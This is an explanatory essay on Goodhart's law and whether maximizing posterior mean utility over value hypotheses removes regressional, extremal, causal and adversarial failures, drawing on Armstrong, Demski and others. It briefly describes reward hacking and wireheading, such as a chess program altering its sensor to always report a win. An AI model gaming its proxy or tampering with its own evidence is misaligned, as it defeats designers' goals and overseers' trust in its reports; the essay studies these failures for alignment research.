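# Which Goodhart Failures Bayesian Averaging over Values Removes

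## The four failures and the rule of maximizing posterior mean utility

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody optimizes for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when a government tries to use it for control. People now also apply the law to schools, companies and machine learning, where they use measurable quantities to pursue goals they cannot measure. For example, a school that wants educated pupils works on raising test scores.

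Designers of artificial agents face the same difficulty. Nobody can write down in full what people want, so any goal a designer gives an agent is a stand-in, and a capable agent will pursue it hard. One proposed remedy is to give the agent several candidate descriptions of what people want. The agent assigns each a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best average score, weighted by those probabilities. Defenders say this removes Goodhart's law altogether if the probabilities are right. Critics answer that the average is only another stand-in. Goodhart's law covers at least four failures, and much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different ones in mind and differ on what counts as a failure.

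### The rule

Suppose Anna is booking a surprise holiday for her father, so she cannot ask him what he would like. The true utility, U, is how much he would enjoy each holiday, and Anna never sees it directly. She could go by hotel ratings, which would then be a proxy, meaning any function that somebody optimizes in place of U. Or she could treat U as uncertain and consider two value hypotheses, or candidates for U, one in which he wants to walk and one in which he wants to rest.

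Before looking for clues, she gives each a probability of one half, which is her prior. Then she notices that he has bought walking boots. She thinks he would have done so with probability 0.6 if he wanted to walk and 0.2 if he wanted to rest. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching figure, giving 0.30 and 0.10, and rescales the results to add up to one. Her posterior, the probabilities after the evidence, is 0.75 for walking and 0.25 for resting.

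| Holiday | Score if he wants to walk | Score if he wants to rest | Posterior mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain hut | 10 | −10 | 5 |
| Lakeside village | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Beach hotel | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the rule. For an action a, take each value hypothesis u, multiply the score u(a) by P(u | D), the probability of that hypothesis given the evidence D, and add up the products. Then choose the a that maximizes

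Σ P(u | D) × u(a), summed over all value hypotheses u.

Anna books the village, which isn't ideal under any hypothesis but does well under all of them. The sum makes sense only if ten points for walking and ten points for resting represent the same amount of enjoyment. If the village were full, the hut would beat the hotel by 5 to 4. Stretching the scores for resting by a third would make the hotel win by about 4.8 to 4.2, even with the same probabilities.

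This is ordinary Bayesian decision theory applied to uncertainty about values. In the textbook case, the agent knows what it wants but is unsure about the state of the world. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) covers this case for a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average, so that a one-in-ten chance of 10 points is worth as much as 1 point for certain. Such an agent can choose its best action separately for each observation, and the posterior is all it needs to keep from what it observed. The derivation assumes that the agent knows the distribution that states and observations come from. The algebra still works if value hypotheses replace the states, but the agent must then know the distribution that value hypotheses and observations come from.

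The idea of applying the rule to values goes back to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which argued that a reward-maximizing agent has a goal that does not match human goals. His alternative, as quoted in the LessWrong wiki entry *value learning*, was "a pool of possible utility functions", each with a probability given the agent's history of actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave a version that learns from rewards. Their example is a chess program that is not told at the start which board positions count as won. After receiving a reward at a position, it drops every utility function that would have assigned that position a different reward and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Since an action leads to a given state only with some probability, u(a) in their version is an average, the sum over states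 s of the probability that a leads to s times u(s).

D can be limited to evidence already observed, or it can include evidence from possible futures. In Anna's case, it is evidence she already has, the boots in the hall. *Value learners & wireheading* describes Dewey's agent as considering the possible futures and scoring each one by the utility functions that would be probable if that future happened. Its D includes evidence that its own action will produce, so it could influence that evidence.

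### Four ways a proxy fails

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the four types in 2017. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper they revised in 2019, gave each a simple model. They picture a regulator who cannot act on the goal itself and sees only a metric. The regulator sets a threshold and permits only those states of the system whose metric lies above it, and optimizing harder means raising the threshold. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the work, illustrates all four types with basketball. (Letters vary in this literature. The MIRI post writes U for the proxy and V for the goal, while the paper uses M and G.)

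Regressional failure is the simplest of the four. The proxy equals the true utility plus some random error, so choosing the highest score selects for both real merit and lucky error, and the chosen option is worth less than its score. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who may be much shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant call this failure the most fundamental of the four and say it cannot be avoided, since any inexact metric diverges from the goal at its highest values.

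In extremal failure, optimization reaches regions where the proxy's known relation to the true utility no longer holds. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. No one could have predicted from ordinary tall people how badly he would play basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to this failure. In model insufficiency, someone fits the proxy to a limited range of cases, as when a straight line fits a curve well over a short stretch, and selection then pushes the system out to where the neglected bend matters. In regime change, the fit may be exactly right where the observations came from, but a different process governs the far region. For example, wind speed follows one relation to height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the air. Better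 data from the familiar range could in principle reveal the bend in the curve, but not the change of regime.

Both of these arise when the regulator merely selects among states. Causal failure requires an intervention, meaning that somebody sets a variable instead of observing it. The proxy and the true utility are correlated when nobody intervenes, but acting on the proxy breaks the correlation. In MIRI's example, somebody who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up basketball.

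Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of causal failure. In the first, the metric and the goal share a cause, and the regulator acts on that cause. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skill removes part of what made scores on two tests correlate, so one test becomes a poorer guide to the other, though the pupils may still be better off. In the second, the regulator acts on an intermediary on the causal path from goal to metric. If learning affects homework and homework determines the grade, giving a pupil finished homework raises the grade without increasing learning. In the third, metric manipulation, the regulator changes the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

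Adversarial failure occurs when another party, or the agent itself, shapes the proxy or the evidence to serve a different goal. For example, hopeful basketball players lie about their height. Sometimes the other party acts first, knowing which metric the regulator will use. In other cases the regulator's own incentive causes the problem, as in the story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", that a British bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras. An agent can also tamper with its own evidence, as when Everitt and Hutter's chess program, if it is clever enough, alters its sensor to always report a win. Researchers call this wireheading.

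### Objections to the taxonomy

The four-way split is still in common use, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it as background to its account of reward hacking, the machine-learning term for an agent exploiting flaws in its proxy. However, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that "adversarial" is very broad and that it refers to agents while the regressional and extremal types refer to statistics, which makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap and that they cover every case. Manheim replied below the post that every failure involving several parties is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

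That reply seems right, and it means that "adversarial" names who caused the failure, while the other labels describe how it happened. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the types often occur together. Wireheading, for example, is metric manipulation by its mechanism, and it is also adversarial because the program's aim has diverged from its designer's. Real cases can be even harder to classify. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example that its writer could not classify, in which people with more status get more agreement from others. The case looks adversarial if others are deliberately flattering the powerful, and regressional if agreement simply comes with status.

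The same forum critic's sharper complaint is that regressional failure is not Goodhart's law at all. If taller people are still better players on average at every height, then height is still a good measure. It is imperfect in the same way before and after anyone selects on it.

Usage of these terms has also drifted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines the regressional type as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, and the extremal type as the point past which more optimization makes things worse. These definitions mix why a proxy fails with how much damage the failure does. The two need to be kept separate because a method can deal with one kind of damage and have no effect on another.

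### What counts as a failure

One complaint against a proxy is that its score was inflated. Abram Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), calls this predictable disappointment, meaning that results foreseeably fall short of the estimate on average. The opposite is calibration, where no systematic correction up or down would improve the estimates. Another complaint is that a better available option was missed, and the most serious is that the result is worse than doing nothing.

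Optimizing a metric can disappoint us without leading to a wrong choice, as Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They write the metric as the goal plus an error and ask what happens to the average goal among options whose metric exceeds a threshold m, as m rises. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b, where a is larger. The average goal then approaches m × a/(a + b). If a is 3 and b is 1, options that pass a high threshold achieve on average only about three quarters of that threshold, so anybody who takes the scores at face value will be disappointed. The correlation between metric and goal within the selected group also falls to zero. Yet the average goal keeps rising without limit, and picking the highest score remains the right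 thing to do. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. In their weak case, the average goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, however hard one optimizes, so better options go unchosen.

In their strong case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the average goal among the options that pass it falls toward 0, so picking an option at random would eventually be better on average.

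How bad that is depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and papers use different baselines. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a standard formal definition of reward hacking asks whether optimizing the proxy lowers expected performance under the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead measures against the "contemporary level", roughly how things stand now. It derives that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, while an agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities can do better than the contemporary level. The same proxy can lead to either outcome, depending on how strongly the agent can optimize it.

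Anna's holiday shows how posterior averaging fares on each count. Suppose her probabilities are right, and consider many fathers who have bought boots. If she books the village, she expects a score of 8 and gets 8, but for three fathers in four she misses a better option, since the hut would have scored 10. If the village is full and she books the hut, she expects 5. Three fathers in four get 10 and one in four gets −10, which averages 5. Her estimate is again right on average, but a quarter of the fathers would have been better off at home. *AISC team report*, the write-up of a 2023 research project on Goodhart's law, derives the general result that maximizing the posterior mean under correct beliefs gives an estimate that is right on average even for the chosen action, though that action may still turn out badly.

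Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that regressional failure is unavoidable is compatible with others' claim that Bayesian reasoning cures it. No rule can always find the best option on incomplete evidence, but shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward the prior mean, can often give an estimate of the chosen option's value that is correct on average.

An agent's estimates can also be right on average without helping it choose well. An agent that ignored all evidence and scored every holiday at the average enjoyment of holidays would never be disappointed on average, but it would choose at random. Even an agent that uses its evidence well will often miss the best option. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, considers a slot machine with several arms, where the agent is unsure which arm pays and never sees the result of its choice. Maximizing expected value means pulling the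 arm most likely to pay. If the arms have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the agent correctly expects a return of 0.4 and picks the wrong arm 60 percent of the time.

Missing a better option is not a fault in the rule if the probabilities are right, since no other way of choosing does better on the same evidence. The probabilities can be right only if, among other things, one of the hypotheses is true, an assumption called realizability. Even then, a critic can object that the average is the wrong thing to maximize when one possible result is ruinous. Anna might reasonably refuse the hut, even at an expected score of 5, if −10 meant a broken hip. Most critics of the rule do not accept the probabilities, though, and if these are wrong, the scores can be inflated again too.

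## The case that averaging over value hypotheses removes all four failures

Defenders of averaging assume that the agent's probabilities are right. A short piece of algebra then shows that no Goodhart failure can foreseeably disappoint the agent, however many options it searches through. Critics accept the algebra but doubt that a real agent's probabilities can come close to being right. Armstrong made the most sustained attempt to show that they can, in a series of posts between 2018 and 2021.

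### Why the chosen action is worth its score on average

The agent needs a correct joint distribution, meaning that for each action it has the right probability for every combination of true utility, evidence and consequences. Correct probabilities for the value hypotheses alone are not enough. Anna would have to be right about how many fathers want to walk, how often each sort of father buys boots, and what a week in the mountain hut is like.

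Write m(a, d) for the posterior mean utility of action a when the evidence D turns out to be d. If the joint distribution is right, this is the expected true utility of a given that evidence:

m(a, d) = E[U(a) | D = d].

The agent searches the available actions and picks the one with the highest m. Call it a\*. Which action this is depends only on d. Once d is fixed, a\* is one definite action, and the equation holds for it as it does for any other:

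E[U(a\*) | D = d] = m(a\*, d).

The left side is what the agent gets on average, and the right side is the score it expected. The equation doesn't include the number of actions, so the two sides are equal whether the agent compared four actions or four billion. It also follows that the scores are calibrated. For example, across all the occasions when the agent's best score was 8, the results will average 8.

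The same equation shows that no other rule does better in expectation. Any other rule picks some action r on the same evidence and gets m(r, d) on average, which can't exceed m(a\*, d), because a\* has the highest score. Choosing at random among several actions yields an average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest score either.

Suppose Anna compares ten thousand holidays and finds a walking tour that would score 12 if her father wants to walk and 1.2 if he wants to rest. Its posterior mean utility is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 9.3. As with the hut, fathers who have bought boots would get that much from it on average. If she had instead picked the hotel with the highest rating out of ten thousand, she would probably have been disappointed, because of the regressional failure that Smith and Winkler analyzed in 2006. The posterior mean avoids this failure because it is right on average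 for each body of evidence, and the evidence determines her choice, whereas an unbiased rating is right on average for each hotel.

The proof assumes that the agent computes m exactly. If it estimates m with a rough simulation, the highest simulated score will again include some luck, unless the agent treats the simulation's output as further noisy evidence.

### Selecting the best result

This can look suspicious to people trained in statistics, who have learned to adjust downward any result they selected for being the highest. In 1994, the statistician A. P. Dawid described the puzzle that a Bayesian draws the same conclusion about a treatment whether she chose it in advance or because it did best.

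Senn's *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's* (2008) illustrates this with a simulation. He drew the true effects of ten drugs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then added measurement error with variance 4. In 500 runs he picked one of the ten at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the highest measurement. In theory, a drug's true effect should average 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of its measured effect. The simulated fraction was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. A drug that measures 5 therefore has an expected true effect of about 1 in both groups, so the winners' estimates need no extra correction for selection.

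That simulation treats the drugs as unrelated. Senn then supposed that they belong to one chemical class, so that each drug's result is also evidence about the others. In his example, the winner's measured effect is 3, the others average 1 and the error variance is 0.5. If the drugs are unrelated, the winner's true effect averages 2. If a hundred drugs were tested and all share the same true effect, Senn's formula gives about 1. The two assumptions still lead to the same conclusions about any drug tested alone.

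*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports that several studies, Senn's among them, trace the Bayesian's apparent immunity to selection to the assumption that the quantities are independent. That claim is too strong for the identity above. When the drugs are related, the shortcut of looking only at the winner's own measurement fails. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) notes that the selection bias is zero when the Bayesian conditions on all the data. Senn's formula gives the same result, because once the winner's measurement and the average of the rest are known, it makes no difference whether the winner was the highest. So D has to include everything the agent saw, and the prior has to reflect how the options are related in the world.

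Selection can also happen earlier, when somebody filters the evidence before the agent sees it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg et al., 2025) contrasts two cases from online product testing. In the first, a company tests many changes, launches those that do well and wants to know how large their effects are. The posterior needs no correction, because the selection factor cancels out of Bayes' rule. In the second, the company tests a single change many times and looks only at the experiments that passed. The estimate then needs correcting, because even a useless change will sometimes pass.

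Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, considers data that reach the analyst only if they fall within a certain set, and argues for using the posterior that accounts for this selection. This is consistent with the identity, because an agent with the right joint distribution has already accounted for the selection. But getting that distribution right can require modeling how the data were selected.

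Demski doubts that averaging solves the problem, but in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he accepts that it would if the true utility function were really sampled from the agent's distribution and that distribution also covered everything that can count as evidence. Maximizing the expectation would then be "the objectively best strategy," he writes, and would eliminate all types of Goodhart failure, because the agent would have already modeled the extreme cases and allowed for adversaries. He adds that the argument would also work if the distribution precisely captured somebody's own uncertainty. He objects that no agent that is a small part of the world can have such a distribution.

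### A thousand things people might care about

Armstrong answers this kind of doubt by arguing that designers know more about their own ignorance than they usually put into the agent. His model in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) has 1,005 variables that people might care about, all starting at 0 and never negative. The agent knows that people care about five specific variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to spread over the variables, with diminishing returns. Investing 200 raises a variable to about 14, which is consistent with a square root.

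A naive agent maximizes the mean of the five known variables. It puts 200 into each and ignores the rest, which include 100 things people want.

The second agent maximizes the expected mean of all 105 variables that matter. Each possible set of 100 is a value hypothesis. There are far too many to list, but the average over them is easy to compute because every unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, and so gets a tenth of the weight of a known one. With square-root returns, the best investment in a variable is proportional to the square of its weight, or about 67 for each known variable and 0.67 for each unknown one.

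Armstrong's third agent assumes that human value is fragile, meaning that losing one important thing entirely can ruin an outcome that is good in every other way. Under each of its hypotheses, an outcome's score is the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter. Any of the unknown variables might be among those 105, so the agent spreads its budget evenly.

The table works out the three allocations under the square-root rule when all variables are equally easy to raise.

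| Agent | Value of each known variable | Value of each unknown variable | Expected total over the 105 that matter | Lowest variable that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| Averages, with hypotheses that take the mean | 8.2 | 0.8 | 122 | 0.8 |
| Averages, with hypotheses that take the minimum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 105 | 1.0 |

The second and third agents follow the same rule and differ only in their hypotheses. Their results differ more when Armstrong makes between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", so that they take far more investment to raise. The agent with mean-based hypotheses leaves the stiff variables barely above 0. Armstrong found this better than the naive result but still unsatisfactory, since people probably care about some of the stiff variables.

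When there are few stiff variables, the agent with minimum-based hypotheses also neglects them, because there is a fair chance that none of them matters. With 40 stiff variables that chance is only about 1.4 percent, so the agent treats nearly everything as something people care about and raises all the variables together. Its results get worse as stiff variables are added, but it never abandons a large group of possible goods to gain a little more of the known ones. Armstrong concluded that before giving up on expected utility, designers should check whether they have put all their knowledge and uncertainty into the utility function.

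In the model, the agent gets a complete list of candidates, which Armstrong named as a gap. He also noted that his variables can only go up, whereas a real agent may suspect people care about something without knowing whether they want more or less of it.

### Treating instructions and fears as evidence

If the agent's hypotheses have to contain so much, designers need ways to supply that knowledge. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) starts with the habit of patching a bad goal. A designer sees a robot about to run over a baby and adds a penalty of 100 for running over babies. The robot then avoids the baby and runs over a vase. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the penalty as an example of what people care about.

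In his grid world, the robot loses 1 point for each turn before it reaches the goal. It has learned from examples that people value about one in six objects, and that each valued object is worth 10 points, a tenth of a baby's value. The robot's best route takes nine turns and runs over two objects of unknown value, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

The estimate that people value one in six objects may be too low. In Armstrong's story, people start at one in twelve, raise the figure to one in nine after some breakages, and stop at one in six even after hearing that they always guess low. In hindsight, they value one in three. The robot can learn from the record of corrections that people underestimate, adopt one in three, and choose a route that risks only one object. Armstrong concludes that if designers account properly for all their uncertainty, "there no longer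 remains a Goodhart problem at all".

*All I know is Goodhart* (2019) considers an agent that knows only that Goodhart's law exists. The paper defines the true utility as the proxy plus an unknown error. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in the average, and the agent simply maximizes the proxy. If the agent also learns that maximizing the proxy turns out worse than doing nothing, it can rule out some errors but not their opposites, so the errors no longer cancel.

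Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on the proxy, a modest plan 6 and an all-out plan 10. The all-out plan's true value is equally likely to be 20 above or 20 below its score. At first it looks best, with an expected value of 10. Once we know it is worse than doing nothing, only the lower value is possible, so its expected value drops to −10 and the modest plan becomes the best option.

How much this helps depends on what the agent knows about the errors. A commenter objected that the agent could find a very different plan with a nearly maximal proxy score, whose error is unrelated to that of the plan it has learned to avoid. In the example, the agent would choose a second all-out plan that scores 9.9. Armstrong replied that nobody can do much with a single bit of information.

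Armstrong did not regard every lopsided choice as a failure, however. In his post on when Goodharting is optimal, a robot can earn points by standing at the left or right end of a row of three squares. It assigns a probability of 50.1 percent to the hypothesis that only the left square counts and 49.9 percent to the hypothesis that only the right one does, so it maximizes the average by staying on the left forever. Even someone who values the right square would accept this rule if they had to pick one before knowing which hypothesis would turn out more probable, because a robot that alternates wastes turns in the middle.

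The robot does compromise when a good compromise exists. A square worth 0.7 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second averages about 0.60, so the robot chooses it over the left square, which averages 0.50. If each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot keeps returning to both sides.

Armstrong used such cases to identify four conditions under which designers need not worry too much about Goodhart effects. The agent has to average over the hypotheses instead of following the most probable one. The ideal utility function has to be among them, without an unfair penalty on its probability. The hypotheses need a common scale, as the holiday scores did. And if the things people value have diminishing returns, the hypotheses have to reflect that. He thought the second condition was the hardest to ensure, since a complicated truth tends to get a lower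 probability than a simple proxy.

The robot in this story never learns more about its values. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an agent that can learn more about the true reward nearly always does worse if it commits to its current average, and Armstrong agreed. The identity still holds for such an agent, as long as the "actions" it compares include plans such as asking first and deciding afterwards.

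### Why a cautious rule needs a reason

Many people would still prefer a more cautious rule. A common proposal is to score each action by its worst result under any value hypothesis and choose the action with the highest score. Armstrong instead takes the minimum over variables within each hypothesis, and the agent then averages over the hypotheses as usual.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues that anyone who prefers the cautious rule must have a reason to think it works better, and that the same reason can improve the average. If averaging would lead to a disaster, the designer can work out how bad it would be and how much is worth giving up to avoid it, then write the answer into the hypotheses. The improved average protects against the disaster while still weighing that protection against other benefits.

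His example has three kinds of variable. Some are ordinary goods that add up. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and the ordinary goods count for nothing if any of these falls below zero. The rest, such as suffering, cause rapidly growing losses as they fall below zero. The agent has candidates for each kind but does not know which ones belong.

Suppose 10 out of 100 candidates for the necessary kind are truly necessary. For an averaging agent, letting one candidate fall below zero reduces the expected value of the ordinary goods by a tenth, so the agent will allow it only for a large enough gain. The cautious agent will not allow it for any gain, since the variable is necessary under some hypothesis. Even more strangely, if one candidate is already below zero, the cautious agent will give up any amount of the ordinary goods for a minute chance of raising that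 variable, because it considers only the worst case.

Armstrong describes the general argument as "not fully proven". He admits that caution may be safer in practice, because people who try to write down all their preferences may be too clever for their own good. He also says his approach can tolerate getting the number of necessary variables somewhat wrong, since this only rescales part of the average. But leaving out a variable, or putting a necessary variable among the ordinary goods, brings back the full Goodhart problem.

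A commenter described a case where planning for the worst hypothesis seems right. An opponent has a limited number of landmines and lays them where a vehicle is most likely to hit one. On Armstrong's argument, the reason for caution would be the opponent's intention, and the agent would include it in its probabilities by expecting mines on the routes it is likely to take. But the opponent chooses in response to the agent, so the agent has to get its probabilities from a theory of how the two will play against each other.

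### What the agent has to be right about

When a commenter asked how Armstrong's 2018 model deals with adversarial agents, he answered, "It doesn't, not really". He gave much the same answer about human values that change over time.

Manheim objected in a comment on the same post that the model covers only some forms of Goodhart error, leaving out regime change and causal errors. Armstrong replied that an agent will optimize more conservatively if it expects a regime change and its utility includes that change. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim judged that people can understand and address regressional and extremal divergences beforehand, and treated causality as an additional challenge.

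Armstrong's reply is correct by the identity. An agent that gives a regime change the right probability will hold back by the right amount. But someone has to include that possibility in the agent's hypotheses or give the agent a way to learn of it. In a comment on the 2019 post about patches, Wei Dai asked what would happen if designers assigned a value of zero, with no uncertainty, to a kind of computation that was in fact terrible. He did not see how the agent could discover the mistake. Armstrong answered that the last part of his post was aspirational and underdeveloped, and that his main point was that Goodhart effects can be defeated in certain circumstances.

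Writing the score out in full shows where the agent could go wrong. With s for an outcome, the posterior mean utility of action a is

Σ P(u | D) × Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(s),

where the first sum runs over value hypotheses u and the second over outcomes s, and P(u | D) is proportional to P(u) × P(D | u). Each of the four failures attacks a different part of this expression, although the regressional and adversarial types both involve P(D | u), the agent's model of how the evidence arose.

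| Failure | What the agent must get right | Where it enters the score | How Anna could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The spread of errors compared with the spread of true values | P(u) and the noise in P(D \| u) | She takes one enthusiastic review at face value |
| Extremal | Values in regions nobody has visited | u(s) for unfamiliar outcomes | She judges a month-long trek by how much her father likes Sunday walks |
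| Causal | The effects of interventions | P(s \| do(a)) | She notices that people with expensive hiking gear enjoy mountains, and buys him the gear |
| Adversarial | The origin of the evidence | Who or what produced D in P(D \| u) | Her brother, who wants to go to the hut himself, left the boots in the hall |

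## The case that the average is only another proxy

The argument for averaging assumes that the agent's probabilities are right, but the most a designer can hope for is that they are fairly good. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski starts from the intuition that if it is dangerous to optimize a nearly right function hard, averaging several of them should not help much, because the average is just another nearly right function. The average may be closer to the truth than the functions in it, and so withstand more optimization before it fails. Demski regards this as a difference of degree and sees no reason why the average wouldn't fail about as badly in the end.

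### The average as a single function

One part of this is literally true. Nothing changes if the agent averages over value hypotheses before it averages over outcomes:

Averaging expected utility over candidate utility functions u, weighted by their probability given the data D, is equivalent to using the single averaged function ū(s) = Σ_u P(u | D) × u(s), because Σ_u P(u | D) × Σ_s P(s | do(a)) × u(s) = Σ_s P(s | do(a)) × ū(s) for every action a. An agent that maximizes this average therefore chooses the same actions as one that maximizes ū, and if ū differs from the true utility function, the agent is still optimizing a proxy.

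The function ū gives each outcome a single number, so an agent certain that ū was the true utility would rank all actions exactly as the uncertain agent does. Anna books the lakeside village because she isn't sure what her father wants. If her sister were certain that he would get 5 points from the hut, 8 from the village and 4 from the hotel, she would book the village too.

The two sisters behave differently only if more evidence is available. If Anna can phone a friend who knows whether their father wants the hut or the hotel, she can book the one he wants and get 10 either way. Without the call she gets 8, so the call is worth up to 2 points to her. The call is worth nothing to her sister, who thinks she already knows the scores. When no more evidence is available, an agent that averages over its uncertainty behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average.

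### Probability as a rate of exchange

Demski thinks uncertainty gives an agent only a weak incentive to hedge, because a moderate gain under many hypotheses can outweigh something terrible under one. His example is an agent that thinks it is equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. It might look for an object that works as both, but if that object is bulkier than either, the agent will do better on average by filling the universe with whichever of the two takes fewer resources to make. Probabilities set the rate at which the agent trades one hypothesis against another, but they don't guarantee any hypothesis a share of the outcome.

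Armstrong's robot does the same thing. It gives a probability of 50.1 percent that the left square is the one that earns points, and 49.9 percent that the right square is. Suppose it has 1,000 turns, and ignore the turns it spends walking. If it stays on the left, it gets either 1,000 points or nothing, for an average of 501. If it splits its turns 501 to 499, it is sure of about 500. The robot stays on the left, which gains it about one point on average but carries a 49.9 percent chance of getting nothing.

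Armstrong calls this optimal because the two hypotheses have no diminishing returns and are mutually exclusive, so a turn that scores under one scores nothing under the other. In his harsher version, one square scores 1.5 if the left hypothesis is true and −0.1 if the right one is, and another square has these scores reversed. The squares average about 0.702 and 0.698, so the robot goes to the first, which is worse than nothing if the right hypothesis is true.

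Armstrong argues that even someone who values the right square would accept the rule in advance. This argument fails if the learning process penalizes the true hypothesis for being complicated, because that hypothesis will then usually come second and the robot will usually ignore it.

Demski's first answer is that the true hypothesis needs more than one half of the probability to be protected. Suppose every hypothesis scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w. The outcome that is best under the truth, with a score of 1, averages at least w even if it scores 0 under every other hypothesis. An outcome that scores 0 under the truth averages at most 1 − w, so it cannot have the highest average when w is above one half. It can when w is below one half, provided it scores highly enough under the other hypotheses.

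The same comparison shows how much protection a larger weight w on the truth gives. An outcome that scores t under the truth averages at most w × t + (1 − w), and the chosen outcome must average at least w, so t is at least 2 − 1/w. With a weight of 0.6, the agent achieves at least a third of the best possible true score. With 0.9, it achieves at least about 89 percent. A designer would probably struggle to justify a probability that high for one exact description of what people want.

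This is a worst case, and a commenter on Demski's post argued that it arises only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If value is fragile, as in Armstrong's minimum-based hypotheses, the agent is likely to keep a little of each variable. Demski answered that some such assumption is necessary, but he preferred to make assumptions about how the agent learns its hypotheses. The probable hypotheses all fit the same data about people, so they should agree on a great deal, which makes it hard to satisfy most of them while badly failing one. He thought this overlap was a promising idea but not enough by itself.

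He also noted that decision theory does not require anyone to accept such sacrifices. An agent could raise each hypothesis's score to the power of that hypothesis's probability, then multiply the results instead of adding the scores. A score of zero under any hypothesis then makes the product zero. With this rule, the robot would split its turns 501 to 499, so each hypothesis's probability would set its share of the turns. Demski suspects that the rule has problems of its own. One is that it gives a lower average result than maximizing the posterior mean if the probabilities are right, though the robot would lose only about one point.

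### When no hypothesis is true

The analysis so far has assumed that one of the hypotheses is true, a condition called realizability. Demski thinks this is implausible for an agent that is only a small part of its world. He also doubts that people have a utility function in the exact sense. If they don't, there is nothing for a hypothesis to match.

Without realizability, more evidence need not bring the agent closer to the truth. Demski mentions beliefs that keep oscillating. Suppose Anna's father likes to walk in summer and rest in winter, but her only two hypotheses are that he always likes walking and that he always likes resting. Each summer she sees three signs that he likes walking, each three times as likely under the first hypothesis, and her odds go from even to 27 to 1. Each winter three opposite signs bring them back to even. Every autumn she is 96 percent sure that he always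 likes walking, which is false, and this repeats however many years she watches him.

One commenter replied that designers can make the true utility realizable by definition. They would specify a process that constructs a person's utility function from observations and count whatever it produces as correct. The commenter conceded that the set of possible utility functions would have to be massive, but said the agent would not need to foresee every problem, only to have values that let it recognize a problem when it arose. Demski replied that methods that do not assume realizability would probably be more robust, partly because the agent may have to manage without such a massive set.

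Another commenter, Maxwell, argued that the truth doesn't have to be among the hypotheses, as long as every plan people would veto is rejected by at least one of them. That isn't enough for an agent that only averages, because good scores under the other hypotheses can outweigh a bad score under one. But a bad score can also give the agent a reason to ask people about the plan.

### Asking before acting

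Maxwell's agent starts with a broad set of hypotheses and asks its overseer questions to narrow them down. It stops when questions can no longer distinguish the remaining hypotheses, or when they all imply the same action in the situations that matter soon. If something unusual happens and the hypotheses imply different actions again, it asks again. A plan that would be terrible under even one plausible hypothesis should prompt a question, because the answer is very valuable. Maxwell therefore expects the agent to prefer plans that look good under many hypotheses.

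Anna's phone call loses value when she is nearly sure that her father wants to walk. At 75 percent, a certain answer is worth 2 points. At 95 percent, the hut averages 9 and the answer is worth 1 point, and at 99 percent it is worth only 0.2. If calling takes away half a point, Anna will call at 95 percent but not at 99 percent. At 99 percent she books the hut without asking, and it scores −10 in the one case in a hundred where he doesn't want to walk.

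Demski answers that an agent won't spend unlimited resources on information. It won't, for example, use a galaxy's resources to learn ever finer details of human preferences. At some point, asking stops being worthwhile, or no available evidence can distinguish the remaining hypotheses. The agent then puts all its optimization power into the mixture of those hypotheses.

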